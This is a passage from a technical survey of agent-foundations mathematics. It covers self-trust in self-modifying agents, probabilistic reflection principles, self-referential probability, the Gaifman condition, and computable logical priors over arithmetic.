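The argument depends mostly on step 3, which assumes more than the truism that the best choice achieves the best value. The agent knows its later choice only as "whatever is best", and step 3 requires it to value that unknown choice at least as highly as it would if it knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

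In Fallenstein and Soares' argument, line 4 was the claim that the successor's reasons for acting are good, and the whole difficulty was proving it. Here the corresponding claim is a premise. The agent starts out certain that its later self will follow the right procedure and confident that the procedure will produce good results. The theorem shows that an agent with that much trust in its later choices sees no gain in rewriting them, but it doesn't show how an agent could acquire that trust. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and hope to ground them in a theory of reasoners with limited computation. They start from logical induction, which includes a theorem about trusting one's own later beliefs.

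*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) tries to supply some of what is missing. Its first result replaces exact faith with faith up to an error ε. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, a rewrite can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action, because the error doesn't grow in the remaining steps. If the agent is also slightly unsure about steps 4 and 5, those errors add to the first.

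If the error never shrank, the agent would still be continually tempted to rewrite itself. The paper therefore considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards, and proves that the apparent advantage of rewriting tends to zero on average. This can hold even if the agent occasionally makes large errors, as long as they become rare enough. For example, the agent could badly misjudge a rewrite at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and at any of those rounds it might make a rewrite it shouldn't.

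The learning result needs further assumptions, and the paper offers three options. The first is to assume that the agent's choices at different observations are statistically independent and that one action is best whatever happens elsewhere. The second is to accept a weaker guarantee, which covers only situations where the agent's preferred action passes a check of this kind. Those situations may not include the best overall outcome. The third is for the agent to commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, at a rate that falls to zero. It doesn't need to try irreversible rewrites, because the fairness assumption equates each one with a pair of ordinary actions. An agent that acts only once can't explore, so it can't use the third option.

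In every version, each rewrite can change at most one response, and the agent uses a single set of beliefs to evaluate itself with and without the rewrite. The paper leaves open the case where an agent builds a new machine that has its own beliefs, because the agent must then reconcile two sets of beliefs.

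## A system that knows its own probabilities

Löb's argument fails for a reasoner whose knowledge of its own probabilities is slightly imprecise. Even a better reasoner couldn't remove this imprecision, because a coherent reasoner that knew its own probabilities exactly would contradict itself. This happens for much the same reason that a language as rich as arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

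### Truth cannot be defined from inside

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula in the language of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Suppose a formula True(x) held of exactly the numbers that code true arithmetical sentences. Then φ ↔ True(φ) would hold for every sentence φ. But a diagonal argument gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not true", so L would be true exactly when it wasn't. Arithmetic does have a formula for "provable in PA". Mercier and colleagues rely on Tarski's theorem for their result about probabilities. No formula can define an assignment that gives 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood, because "x has probability 1" would then define truth.

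The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* describes two standard responses. The more popular is a tower of languages, each with a word for truth that applies only to the languages below it. The other is to let some sentences, such as L, be neither true nor false. But then a great many sentences about self-reference have no truth value, including ones that nobody would call paradoxical, and the language cannot express that a given sentence lacks one.

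Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried a third response in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They gave the language a word for probability instead of truth, and asked how well a reasoner could know the probabilities it assigns.

### Exact self-knowledge

Adding a symbol Pr to the language of a theory T, such as the set theory ZFC, lets us write sentences such as "Pr(φ) < 0.3", where φ may itself contain Pr. Let P(φ) be the probability that the reasoner actually gives φ. Pr is the reasoner's symbol for P, but coherence alone doesn't ensure that the reasoner's beliefs about Pr match P. For example, a coherent reasoner could give φ probability 1 and also be certain that Pr(φ) is not 1.

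The obvious requirement is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

No coherent assignment meets it. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* goes through the proof, which uses a sentence G equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1".

1. Suppose P(G) < 1. Then the reasoner is certain that Pr(G) < 1. That is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
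2. Suppose P(G) = 1. Then the reasoner is certain of G, and so certain that Pr(G) < 1. Reading the requirement from right to left, P(G) < 1, which is another contradiction.

### Knowing them to any number of decimal places

Christiano and colleagues kept the requirement in one direction only. Their reflection principle is:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

If the true probability lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the principle with the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P(W) were 0.29, the reasoner would be certain that Pr(W) < 0.3 and therefore certain of W, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were 0.31, the reasoner would be certain that Pr(W) > 0.3, so P(W) would be 0. The only consistent value is exactly 0.3.

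The argument stops at 0.3 because the principle covers only open intervals, which leave out their endpoints. The reasoner is certain that Pr(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, and in every narrower open interval around 0.3. But no open interval that ends at 0.3 contains 0.3, so the principle doesn't settle whether the reasoner believes Pr(W) < 0.3. The reasoner gives that claim a probability of 0.3, since the claim is equivalent to W, and gives 0.7 to the claim that Pr(W) is 0.3 or more. If the principle also covered closed intervals, which include their endpoints, the reasoner would be certain that Pr(W) is exactly 0.3. It would then reject W, and the contradiction would return.

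The original G gets probability 1, because step 1 of the proof still rules out anything lower and step 2 no longer works. Oddly, the reasoner is certain of G and therefore certain that Pr(G) < 1, which is false. It's also certain that Pr(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, so its error is smaller than any positive fraction.

### Why such probabilities exist

The sentence W illustrates the idea of the existence proof. Suppose a reasoner is given a proposed value x for P(W), but knows x only through the open intervals that contain it. The reasoner must assign W probability 1 if x is below 0.3 and 0 if x is above 0.3, but it can assign any value from 0 to 1 if x is exactly 0.3. The graph of these values against x is a step with a vertical side at 0.3, and the diagonal line where the assigned value equals x crosses that side at height 0.3.

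The full proof does this for all sentences at once. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give every theorem of T probability 1. For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to every sentence of the form a < Pr(φ) < b that is true of P. The aim is to find a P that belongs to f(P), because such a P satisfies the reflection principle.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point, meaning a P that belongs to f(P), under a few conditions. The set A must be convex (any weighted average of two members is a member) and compact, and it is. Each f(P) must be convex and non-empty. It is convex because if two assignments give a sentence probability 1, so does any weighted average of them. To show that it is non-empty, we can take any model of T, interpret Pr as P, and give probability 1 to every sentence true in that model.

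Finally, if assignments P₁, P₂, … approach P, and members of f(P₁), f(P₂), … approach Q, then Q must belong to f(P). This also requires the intervals to be open. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then Pₙ(φ) eventually does too, so the members are eventually certain that a < Pr(φ) < b, and so is Q. With closed intervals this could fail, because the values 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001, … approach 0.3 but all lie outside a closed interval that ends at 0.3.

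Kakutani's theorem provides no method for finding the fixed point. Yudkowsky says the group had shown that such probabilities should exist but not how to compute them. The proof also requires that the axioms of T not contain Pr. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that with ZFC, this means the condition that picks out a set's members can't contain Pr.

The group reached the result a day after a week-long workshop was due to end. Christiano had arrived with the idea of a fixed point, and all four spent the week proving that one version after another couldn't work. Yudkowsky says that if they hadn't been trying to solve a problem about agents, this would have been just another batch of impossibility results.

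### Does the principle say enough?

Another reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that a principle with an implication in only one direction requires very little. The reasoner has to be certain of the correct statements about its probabilities, but the principle may not stop it from being certain of incorrect ones too. It might satisfy the principle trivially by giving probability 1 to every sentence of the form a < Pr(φ) < b.

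One of the authors replied that coherence excludes this, because "Pr(φ) < 0.4" and "Pr(φ) > 0.6" can't both have probability 1. The principle also has a converse:

if P(a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose P(φ) were below a. The reasoner would then be certain that Pr(φ) < a, and would give a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b probability 0. The same goes for values above b. So if the reasoner gives even a 1% chance that its probability for φ is between 0.6 and 0.7 inclusive, then it is. Only exact comparisons are unreliable. The author was happy to accept this, because programmers never rely on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers either.

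This answers the worry about trivial solutions, but errors at the boundary can still be surprising. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers a sentence M that is equivalent to "if Pr(M) > 0, then Pr(θ) = 1", where θ is a sentence with P(θ) < 1. Suppose P(M) were positive. The reasoner would then be certain that Pr(M) > 0, so it would give a positive probability to Pr(θ) = 1, and by the converse P(θ) would be 1. Since it isn't, P(M) = 0. But then the "if" part of M is false of the reasoner's actual probabilities, so M is true of them, and the reasoner gives probability 0 to a true statement about itself.

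For many sentences the principle allows several values. *Meditations* calls a sentence H a truth-teller if it is equivalent to "Pr(H) > a", and shows that P(H) can only be 0, a or 1, but cannot narrow it down further. The problem also arises outside logic, and *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) describes a yoga student who can do a handstand if and only if her confidence that she can is at least a half. Either full confidence or none would turn out to be justified.

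The gap also affects decisions. In an example from the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, an agent can take option B, which pays 5, or option A, which pays 10 unless a certain sentence J is true, in which case it pays nothing. J is equivalent to "Pr(J) < 0.1", so P(J) = 0.1 and A looks worth 9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. The reflection principle doesn't constrain what the agent believes conditional on choosing A, since choosing A has probability 0. The agent may think that if it chose A, J would probably be true, which makes A worth less than 5. It therefore chooses B, as it expected to, without violating the principle. Another participant had run into similar problems when applying the principle to updateless decision theory, and concluded that it is too weak for agents that choose in this way. Requiring the same self-knowledge conditional on every possible choice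 doesn't work either, because the agent would then have to imagine choosing A while knowing that A isn't the best choice.

### Certain that there is a number, but not which

The reasoner's tiny error about G greatly affects what it believes about numbers. A coherent assignment P amounts to a probability distribution over complete theories. To draw a theory from this distribution, we go through all the sentences in order. Whenever the sentences already added leave φ undecided, we add either φ or its negation, choosing φ with the probability P gives it conditional on those sentences. The finished theory is consistent and contains φ with probability P(φ).

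With probability 1, the lottery draws a theory that contains G and therefore "Pr(G) < 1". For each fraction ε above 0, the theory also contains "Pr(G) > 1 − ε" with probability 1. There are only countably many fractions, so with probability 1 the theory contains all of these sentences. It then places Pr(G) below 1 but above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, where no ordinary number lies.

Such a theory can only describe a non-standard model of arithmetic, which contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... but also infinitely large ones, whose reciprocals are smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. Every coherent assignment that satisfies the reflection principle gives probability 0 to the theories that describe the ordinary numbers alone. Christiano and colleagues had described their method as tolerating an infinitesimal error, and for G the error is literally infinitesimal.

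The reasoner is certain that Pr(G) < 1, and therefore that some whole number n satisfies Pr(G) < 1 − 1/n. But it gives probability 0 to this inequality holding for n = 1, for n = 2, and for any other particular number. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, says that the construction badly fails the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, …, n has it. Agents in the procrastination paradox, which also affects this construction, have the same sort of belief about when someone will press the button.

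The lottery excludes the ordinary numbers because it uses countable additivity. If the probability that one of infinitely many exclusive events happens need not equal the sum of their separate probabilities, one can spread the same probabilities over theories of the ordinary numbers and keep a version of the reflection principle. This doesn't help with n, because the reasoner still assigns the same probabilities to sentences.

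### The reasoner cannot believe in its own reflection principle

We can verify from outside that the reasoner satisfies the reflection principle, but to trust a later version of itself, the reasoner would need to believe something like the principle. Let K be the single sentence "Pr is coherent, and for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1". The original paper showed that a reasoner satisfying the principle can't be certain of such a statement about itself. A further theorem shows that the reasoner must give K probability 0.

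The proof assumes that P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle, and it uses a sentence D equivalent to "Pr(K → D) < 1".

1. Suppose K is true and Pr(K → D) < 1. By the second half of K, the inequality itself has Pr equal to 1. The inequality is equivalent to D, so Pr(D) = 1. By coherence Pr(K → D) = 1 as well, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So if K is true, Pr(K → D) = 1, and D is false. T can prove this, which means that P(K and D) = 0.
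3. Suppose P(K) > 0. K → D fails exactly when K is true and D is false. By step 2 this has probability P(K), so P(K → D) = 1 − P(K), which is less than 1.
4. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain that Pr(K → D) < 1. So it is certain of D.
5. Then P(K and D) = P(K) > 0, which contradicts step 2.

A reasoner can condition on anything to which it gives a positive probability, but here P(K) = 0, so it can't condition on K. With even a tiny positive probability, it could have supposed K true, adopted the resulting beliefs, and perhaps repeated the process to gain more and more trust in itself.

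Some assignments satisfy the reflection principle and are certain of their own coherence, while others are certain of K but don't satisfy the principle. Even if K allows a small fixed error, a more elaborate self-referential sentence still seems to defeat it, but the argument for this was only a sketch.

### What philosophers have given up instead

Philosophers use "probabilism" for the requirement that a rational person's degrees of belief be coherent, and "introspection" for exact self-knowledge. Campbell-Moore illustrates the conflict between them with an example adapted from Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that she'll be promoted is below 1/2. If Alice knows this, no degree of belief lets her be coherent and also know her own mind. If it is below 1/2, she can tell that she'll be promoted, and otherwise she can tell that she won't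 be.

One reply is that Alice should never believe this about her boss. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person can't accept that her own beliefs are reliably wrong. Campbell-Moore answers that this reply doesn't work for a sentence π that is equivalent to "the probability of π is not at least 1/2", because the equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic.

Banning self-reference from the language also seems wrong. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate named Smith, who doesn't know he will win the election, says that he has little confidence in whatever the next Prime Minister says today. His remark is ordinary English, and it refers to itself only because he goes on to win.

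In 2013, Michael Caie took the conflict as a reason to doubt probabilism. A standard argument for coherence is that incoherent beliefs are needlessly inaccurate. Caie proposed judging beliefs only by their accuracy in situations that could occur if the person held them. Let Alice's degrees of belief be x for promotion and y for no promotion, and measure inaccuracy by squared error. If x is below 1/2, she gets promoted, and the error on x alone is more than 1/4. If x = 1/2 and y = 1, she isn't promoted, and her total error is exactly 1/4. The best coherent choice, x = y = 1/2, has a total error of 1/2. So by Caie's standard, Alice's best degrees of belief add up to 1.5.

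Campbell-Moore finds that the same standard can also require negative degrees of belief, or different degrees of belief in logically equivalent sentences, and that which beliefs it requires depends on how one measures inaccuracy. These seem good reasons to reject the standard rather than probabilism. Campbell-Moore suggests that Alice should judge possible beliefs by how accurate they look given her present beliefs.

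Campbell-Moore's own proposal in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead gives up the requirement that every sentence have one definite probability. It extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages, starting with those that don't mention truth. In the extension, a sentence about probabilities gets a value once enough is known about the sentence inside it. Suppose there are three equally likely possible worlds, and φ is true in one, false in another and still undecided in the third. Then "The probability of φ is at least 0.3" is true and "at least 0.7" is false, but "at least 0.5" has no value yet.

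Most sentences eventually get a single probability, but π only ever gets a range. Coherence in the usual sense fails, since "π or not π" doesn't get probability 1 either. A new form of introspection still holds, in which if it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least r, then that claim has probability 1. This principle doesn't apply to π, because no stage marks as true either the claim that π's probability is at least 1/2 or the claim that it isn't. The construction can also meet a suitable version of the Gaifman condition, which Christiano and colleagues' construction can't.

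The thesis that discusses Alice also develops an alternative, a "revision theory" that keeps ordinary logic and coherence. However, this theory produces an endless sequence of interpretations of the language, with no clear reason to call any of them the right one. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgement on sentences like π.

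In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb keep coherence and ordinary logic and ask how much self-knowledge can be added. Their basic system combines the usual laws of probability with a rule that whatever the system proves, including statements about probability itself, has probability 1. They don't assume that whatever has probability 1 is true, because combining that assumption with the rule would produce a version of the liar paradox. The basic system is consistent, and all its theorems are true when its numbers are the ordinary ones.

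A second system adds the Gaifman condition as an axiom. It's still consistent, and it proves no false statements of pure mathematics. But it is ω-inconsistent: for some property, it proves that some number has the property, and also proves that 0 doesn't have it, that 1 doesn't, and so on for every number. The paper calls this almost as bad as a plain contradiction and recommends the first system, whose probabilities, like those of Christiano and colleagues, lack the Gaifman condition.

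Even the basic system becomes inconsistent if one adds the introspection axiom "if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1". The converse, "if Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1, then Pr(φ) = 1", can be added consistently. The system proves for each of its theorems separately that it has probability 1, but it can't consistently be extended to prove the general statement that all its theorems have probability 1.

Cieśliński and colleagues point out that, despite their proof against the first of these axioms, it can still be true of some probabilities that obey the basic system. The contradiction depends on the rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1, and the rule applies to the principle only if the principle is an axiom. As with the sentence K, a reasoner may have the self-knowledge but be unable to be certain that it does.

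They use the system to test a principle the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, which is that if you suppose you'll give φ probability a tomorrow, you should give it probability a now. Critics had objected that you might take a drug tomorrow that makes you confident you can fly. Van Fraassen thought the version without a time gap was uncontroversial. In that version, Pr(φ | Pr(φ) = a) = a whenever Pr(φ) = a has positive probability.

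Adding it to the basic system as an axiom leads to a contradiction through the sentence G from the start of this section. Suppose "Pr(G) = 1" had a positive probability. Conditional on that sentence, G should have probability 1, but G is equivalent to Pr(G) < 1, so its conditional probability is 0. Hence "Pr(G) = 1" has probability 0. Since that sentence is equivalent to the negation of G, the system has proved that Pr(G) = 1. The system's own rule gives this theorem probability 1, which contradicts the earlier result that it has probability 0. The version with a time gap also fails for anyone who learns nothing overnight, because tomorrow's probabilities are the same as today's.

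## Computable probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic

Christiano and colleagues showed that their self-referential probabilities exist, but not how to calculate them. No program could calculate them, because no program can compute probabilities that are coherent with PA for all the sentences of a language containing arithmetic. This is true even when the probabilities are not self-referential.

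A proof that no such program exists has to use the refutable sentences as well as the theorems. It isn't enough that no program can recognise exactly the theorems, because a coherent assignment may also give probability 1 to sentences that PA leaves undecided, so a probability of 1 doesn't identify a theorem.

Suppose a program approximates every probability in a coherent assignment to within 1/4. Its result is then at least 3/4 for a theorem and at most 1/4 for a refutable sentence. Let Sorter be a program that outputs "yes" if this result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Sorter outputs "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence, and it may output either for other sentences. A new version of Contrary obtains its own text and runs Sorter on the sentence "Contrary outputs 0".

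1. If Sorter says yes, Contrary outputs 1. PA can prove this from a record of the run, so PA refutes the sentence, and Sorter should have said no.
2. If Sorter says no, Contrary outputs 0. PA can prove this too, so Sorter should have said yes.

So there is no such program. Allowing an error of 0.49 doesn't help, because every theorem would still get a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below it. An error of 0.5 is trivial to achieve by always printing 0.5.

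### Richer languages and less accessible probabilities

Carnap, whose inductive logic Putnam criticised, had assigned probabilities only to the sentences of a very small language, which had names for individuals and a few predicates such as "is red" but no way to say "all" or "some". Putnam wanted a language rich enough for the whole of empirical science, and also thought of an inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues report that Haim Gaifman credits Putnam with first seeing the trade-off between these aims, and that Gaifman considers it an important problem that philosophers of probability have neglected.

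Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, introduced probabilities for full first-order languages, which have "all" and "some". Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, made arithmetic central. Their language consists of arithmetic plus some empirical symbols, such as a predicate H, where H(13) means that the 13th toss of a coin lands heads. Each possible world specifies how every toss lands, while arithmetic is the same in all worlds. Because it includes arithmetic, the language can express sophisticated hypotheses about the tosses, for instance that some program could print the whole sequence.

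Gaifman and Snir place three conditions on probabilities:

- A sentence that is true in every world has probability 1.
- If two sentences are never true together, the probability that one of them holds is the sum of their probabilities.
- The probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition, so "some number has this property" gets the limit of the probabilities of "one of 0, 1, …, n has it".

Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatic to give probability 0 to a consistent sentence, because no later evidence can raise that probability. Under certain general conditions, two people who are dogmatic about the same sentences will, with probability 1, come to agree as evidence accumulates. But they also proved that less dogmatic probabilities have to be more complex. Putnam's diagonal sequence gives a simple example. The predictor it is constructed against gives each digit a probability of at most 1/2, so the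 first n digits get at most 2⁻ⁿ and the entire sequence gets 0. The predictor is therefore dogmatic about a sequence that a program could generate.

Every arithmetical sentence has the same truth value in all worlds, so its probability is 1 if it's true and 0 if it's false. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines such an assignment. Gaifman and Snir knew this, and measured the complexity of an assignment only by its values on elementary sentences, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 7 doesn't". Those values determine all the others. For a fair coin they are very simple, since any n specified results have probability 2⁻ⁿ.

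Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves arithmetic out of the measurement, although arithmetic was included to give probabilities to more complex sentences. They also consider measuring complexity on a limited class of arithmetical sentences. For the probabilities to be computable, that class could contain only sentences whose quantifiers all have bounds, like "every even number from 4 to a million is the sum of two primes", and they reject this restriction as draconian. Gaifman and Snir's measure seems reasonable if arithmetic is only a background for hypotheses about coins, but it doesn't help a reasoner who is unsure about the arithmetic.

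### What the Gaifman condition costs

The Gaifman condition is attractive because it lets a reasoner learn general claims from instances. Let A be the claim that every toss lands heads, and Aₙ the claim that the first n do. Since A implies Aₙ, the probability of A after n heads is P(A)/P(Aₙ). Suppose P(A) = 0.2. Under the Gaifman condition, P(Aₙ) falls towards 0.2 as n grows, so the ratio tends to 1. Without the condition, P(Aₙ) might never fall below 0.25, and then no number of heads could raise the probability of A above 0.8. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter and colleagues included this kind of confirmation among the properties they wanted in a prior (probabilities assigned before seeing evidence), and proved that some priors have all of those properties.

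The Gaifman condition has a far stronger effect in arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and PA can prove or refute this for any particular number. If the conjecture is true, a coherent reasoner therefore gives every instance probability 1 from the start. The Gaifman condition then requires the reasoner to give the conjecture itself probability 1 too, without first gathering evidence.

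Mercier and colleagues prove that the same happens to every sentence of arithmetic. If P is coherent with PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, P gives 1 to all the truths and 0 to all the falsehoods. The proof adds one quantifier at a time:

1. Consider "some number passes the test C", where a program can carry out the test. If this is true, PA proves it by checking an example, so its probability is 1. If it's false, PA refutes C(0), C(1) and every other instance, so the claim that one of the first n numbers passes has probability 0 for every n. By the Gaifman condition the whole sentence has probability 0.
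2. A sentence of the form "every number fails the test" is the negation of one of these. Its probability is 1 minus the other's, so P is right about it as well.
3. Now put "there is an x such that" in front of a sentence from step 2. If the result is true, some particular number makes it true, and P gives the claim about that number 1. The longer sentence then gets 1 too. If the result is false, the claim has probability 0 for each number, and so for any finite collection of them, and the Gaifman condition again gives 0.
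4. Alternating steps 2 and 3 covers sentences with any number of quantifiers.

Step 1 alone would solve the halting problem, because "this program halts" is a sentence of the form described in that step. By step 4 the reasoner has no uncertainty left about arithmetic, and Tarski's theorem implies that its probabilities cannot even be defined in the language of arithmetic.

Dropping only the Gaifman condition wouldn't help, since Gaifman and Snir's first condition already gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. The first two conditions don't guarantee countable additivity, which Mercier and colleagues rely on when they argue that those conditions imply the Gaifman condition for empirical sentences as well as arithmetical ones. For example, someone whose probabilities satisfy the first two conditions could be certain that exactly one toss in an endless sequence lands heads, yet give each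 particular toss probability 0 of landing heads. This violates the Gaifman condition. The conclusion about definability still holds, since it needs only the sentences of pure arithmetic.

### From truth to provability

Mercier and colleagues' remedy is to drop the Gaifman condition and replace "true in every world" with "provable in PA". The remaining conditions are those of coherence. An undecided sentence can now have any probability that fits with the probabilities of the other sentences, and some coherent assignments are limit-computable.

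The simplest probability assignment comes from a standard method of completing a theory. The method starts with the theorems of PA and goes through a list of all the sentences of the language. It adds each sentence unless the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it adds the negation. The resulting theory is consistent and contains each sentence or its negation. The assignment gives probability 1 to the sentences in the theory and 0 to the rest.

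No program can carry this out directly, since it would have to determine that no refutation exists. But a program can make provisional decisions. At stage n it goes through the list using only proofs of up to n symbols, and accepts any sentence for which it finds no refutation. If it later finds one, it changes its decision about that sentence, and perhaps about the sentences after it.

The guesses eventually settle. We can write 0 for each sentence the program accepts and 1 for each sentence it replaces with its negation. Whenever the program revises its decisions about the first k sentences, the first digit to change goes from 0 to 1, so the binary number formed by the first k digits increases. This can happen at most 2ᵏ − 1 times, which is 1,023 for ten sentences. Unless the program reaches that maximum, an observer can't tell whether more revisions will follow.

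Probabilities of 0 and 1 are useless for learning, because conditioning on evidence never changes them. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several completed theories. For example, we can build three theories from PA together with different results for two coin tosses:

| Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/2 |
| Heads | Tails | 1/4 |
| Tails | Tails | 1/4 |

The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it. Heads on toss 2 starts with a probability of 1/2, which rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 after heads on toss 1. The same method works for undecided arithmetical sentences. For example, we could put a weight of 0.9 on a theory built from "PA is consistent" and 0.1 on one built from its negation.

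A mixture of limit-computable assignments is limit-computable, because a weighted sum of converging guesses also converges. Its conditional probabilities are limit-computable too, because they are ratios of limit-computable quantities. However, a mixture of finitely many theories is very dogmatic, because the reasoner can learn nothing more once the evidence has eliminated all but one theory.

No coherent assignment can be approximated from below, with the current value always a lower bound on the final one. If one could, subtracting the lower bound for the negation of φ from 1 would give an upper bound for φ. A program could wait until the two bounds for φ were within 1/4 of each other, and would then have approximated P(φ) to within 1/4, which no program can do for every sentence. Approximation from above fails in the same way. Limit-computability is therefore the best of the grades considered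 here that a coherent assignment can reach.

Mercier and colleagues give a longer proof of this, which also shows why probabilities are no easier to compute than complete theories. Given any coherent P, we can go through the sentences and, at each one, add either the sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far positive. At least one choice always works, and if P is computable or approximable from below, a program can eventually recognise a choice that does. The program would then list a complete, consistent extension of PA. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out, so P can't be computable or approximable from below.

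### Theories made of random sentences

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) had already described a much less dogmatic limit-computable prior, motivated by Solomonoff's method of prediction. Applying Solomonoff's method directly to the truth values of a numbered list of sentences wouldn't take into account what the sentences say, so even after accepting A, the method would still give some probability to the negation of A.

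Demski instead generates whole theories at random. A simple grammar produces sentences by choosing their symbols with fixed probabilities, so that short sentences tend to be more likely than long ones. Draw a sentence, discard it if it contradicts the sentences already accepted, and otherwise accept it. Continue forever. The probability of φ is the chance that the process ever accepts φ. Demski's version starts from nothing, but if we start from PA, the probabilities are coherent with PA:

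- A theorem never contradicts anything the process has accepted. It has the same positive chance of being the next sentence drawn every time, so with probability 1 the process accepts it eventually.
- The process always discards a refutable sentence.
- For every φ, the process eventually accepts φ or its negation, since at least one of them is always admissible. So if A and B exclude each other, a finished theory contains "A or B" exactly when it contains one of them, and it never contains both. Their probabilities therefore add up.

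This prior gives a positive probability to every sentence that PA doesn't refute, because any such sentence might be the first one drawn.

No program can reliably discard contradictions, for the same reason that none can reliably complete a theory, so Demski approximates this step by repeated sampling. In round t, Demski's program draws sentences until it gets φ or its negation. After each draw, it spends t steps looking for a contradiction and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. Early rounds often accept inconsistent sets of sentences, but this becomes rarer as t grows, and the proportion of rounds that end in φ converges to P(φ).

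At a finite stage, the program treats a theorem as undecided if its proof is too long to find. Demski sees some merit in this, since a reasoner with limited time should be unsure about such a theorem. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues modify Demski's process by drawing random programs and treating their outputs as lists of claims. They prove that the modified process's probabilities can reflect some patterns among theorems before it finds the proofs. Coherence in the limit doesn't require this.

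Demski's prior is hard to compute because its consistency check needs an answer to the halting problem, as *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes. The number of draws is not the obstacle. If φ and its negation each have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming up at each draw, then after 10,000 draws the chance that the process has accepted neither is below 1 in 20,000.

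Sam Eisenstat's variant, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, makes this check easy. It requires only that the accepted sentences be consistent as combinations of "and", "or" and "not". It treats a sentence like "Every number is even" as a single unit, so a truth table can settle whether a finite set of sentences is acceptable. A program can then compute the prior to within any chosen error. However, the prior no longer respects all the theorems of PA. Eisenstat gives an update rule that converges to a coherent assignment and prevents anyone from continually pushing the reasoner's probabilities up and down by choosing which proofs to reveal.

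### Believing every true generalisation

Demski concedes that in the original prior, seeing more and more instances of a general claim doesn't raise its probability to 1. If the process starts from PA, one clear example is "PA is consistent", which says that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, PA proves this for each particular number, so every instance already has probability 1. But the process might draw "PA is inconsistent" first, and the chance of this never falls to zero. Demski remarks that this fits the meaning of sentences in first-order logic, which can't exclude non-standard models, but seems undesirable in other cases.

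A natural repair is to require the Gaifman condition only for Π₁ statements, which have the form "for every n, C(n)", where C(n) can be checked for any given n. Goldbach's conjecture and "PA is consistent" are examples. A reasoner that ended up certain of every true Π₁ statement would be certain that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

Even giving probability 1 to every true Π₁ statement is incompatible with coherence and limit-computability. Garrabrant and colleagues state this as a conflict between requirements 1, 2 and 13 on their list. We can prove it by repeating the argument about Contrary, this time letting Contrary check whether any given program halts. Suppose P is coherent and limit-computable, and gives probability 1 to every true Π₁ statement. Contrary can then compute P, because it can determine when a sequence of guesses has settled to within 1/4. It approximates the probability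 of "Contrary outputs 0", then outputs 1 if the result is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

Whatever Contrary outputs, a record of its run consists of ordinary calculation and answers to halting questions. PA can prove each answer "it halts", and each answer "it never halts" is a true Π₁ statement. All of these have probability 1, so the true statement about what Contrary outputs also has probability 1. By coherence the false one has probability 0, so Contrary has given the wrong output.

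In July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski wrote up a related theorem that needs much less than full coherence, in *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences will disbelieve true Π2 sentences*. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that C(x, y)". One example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), if an agent converges towards probability 1 on a true Π₁ statement as it sees unboundedly many examples, then this and some plausible coherence properties together imply "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities assigned to some short true Π2 statements."

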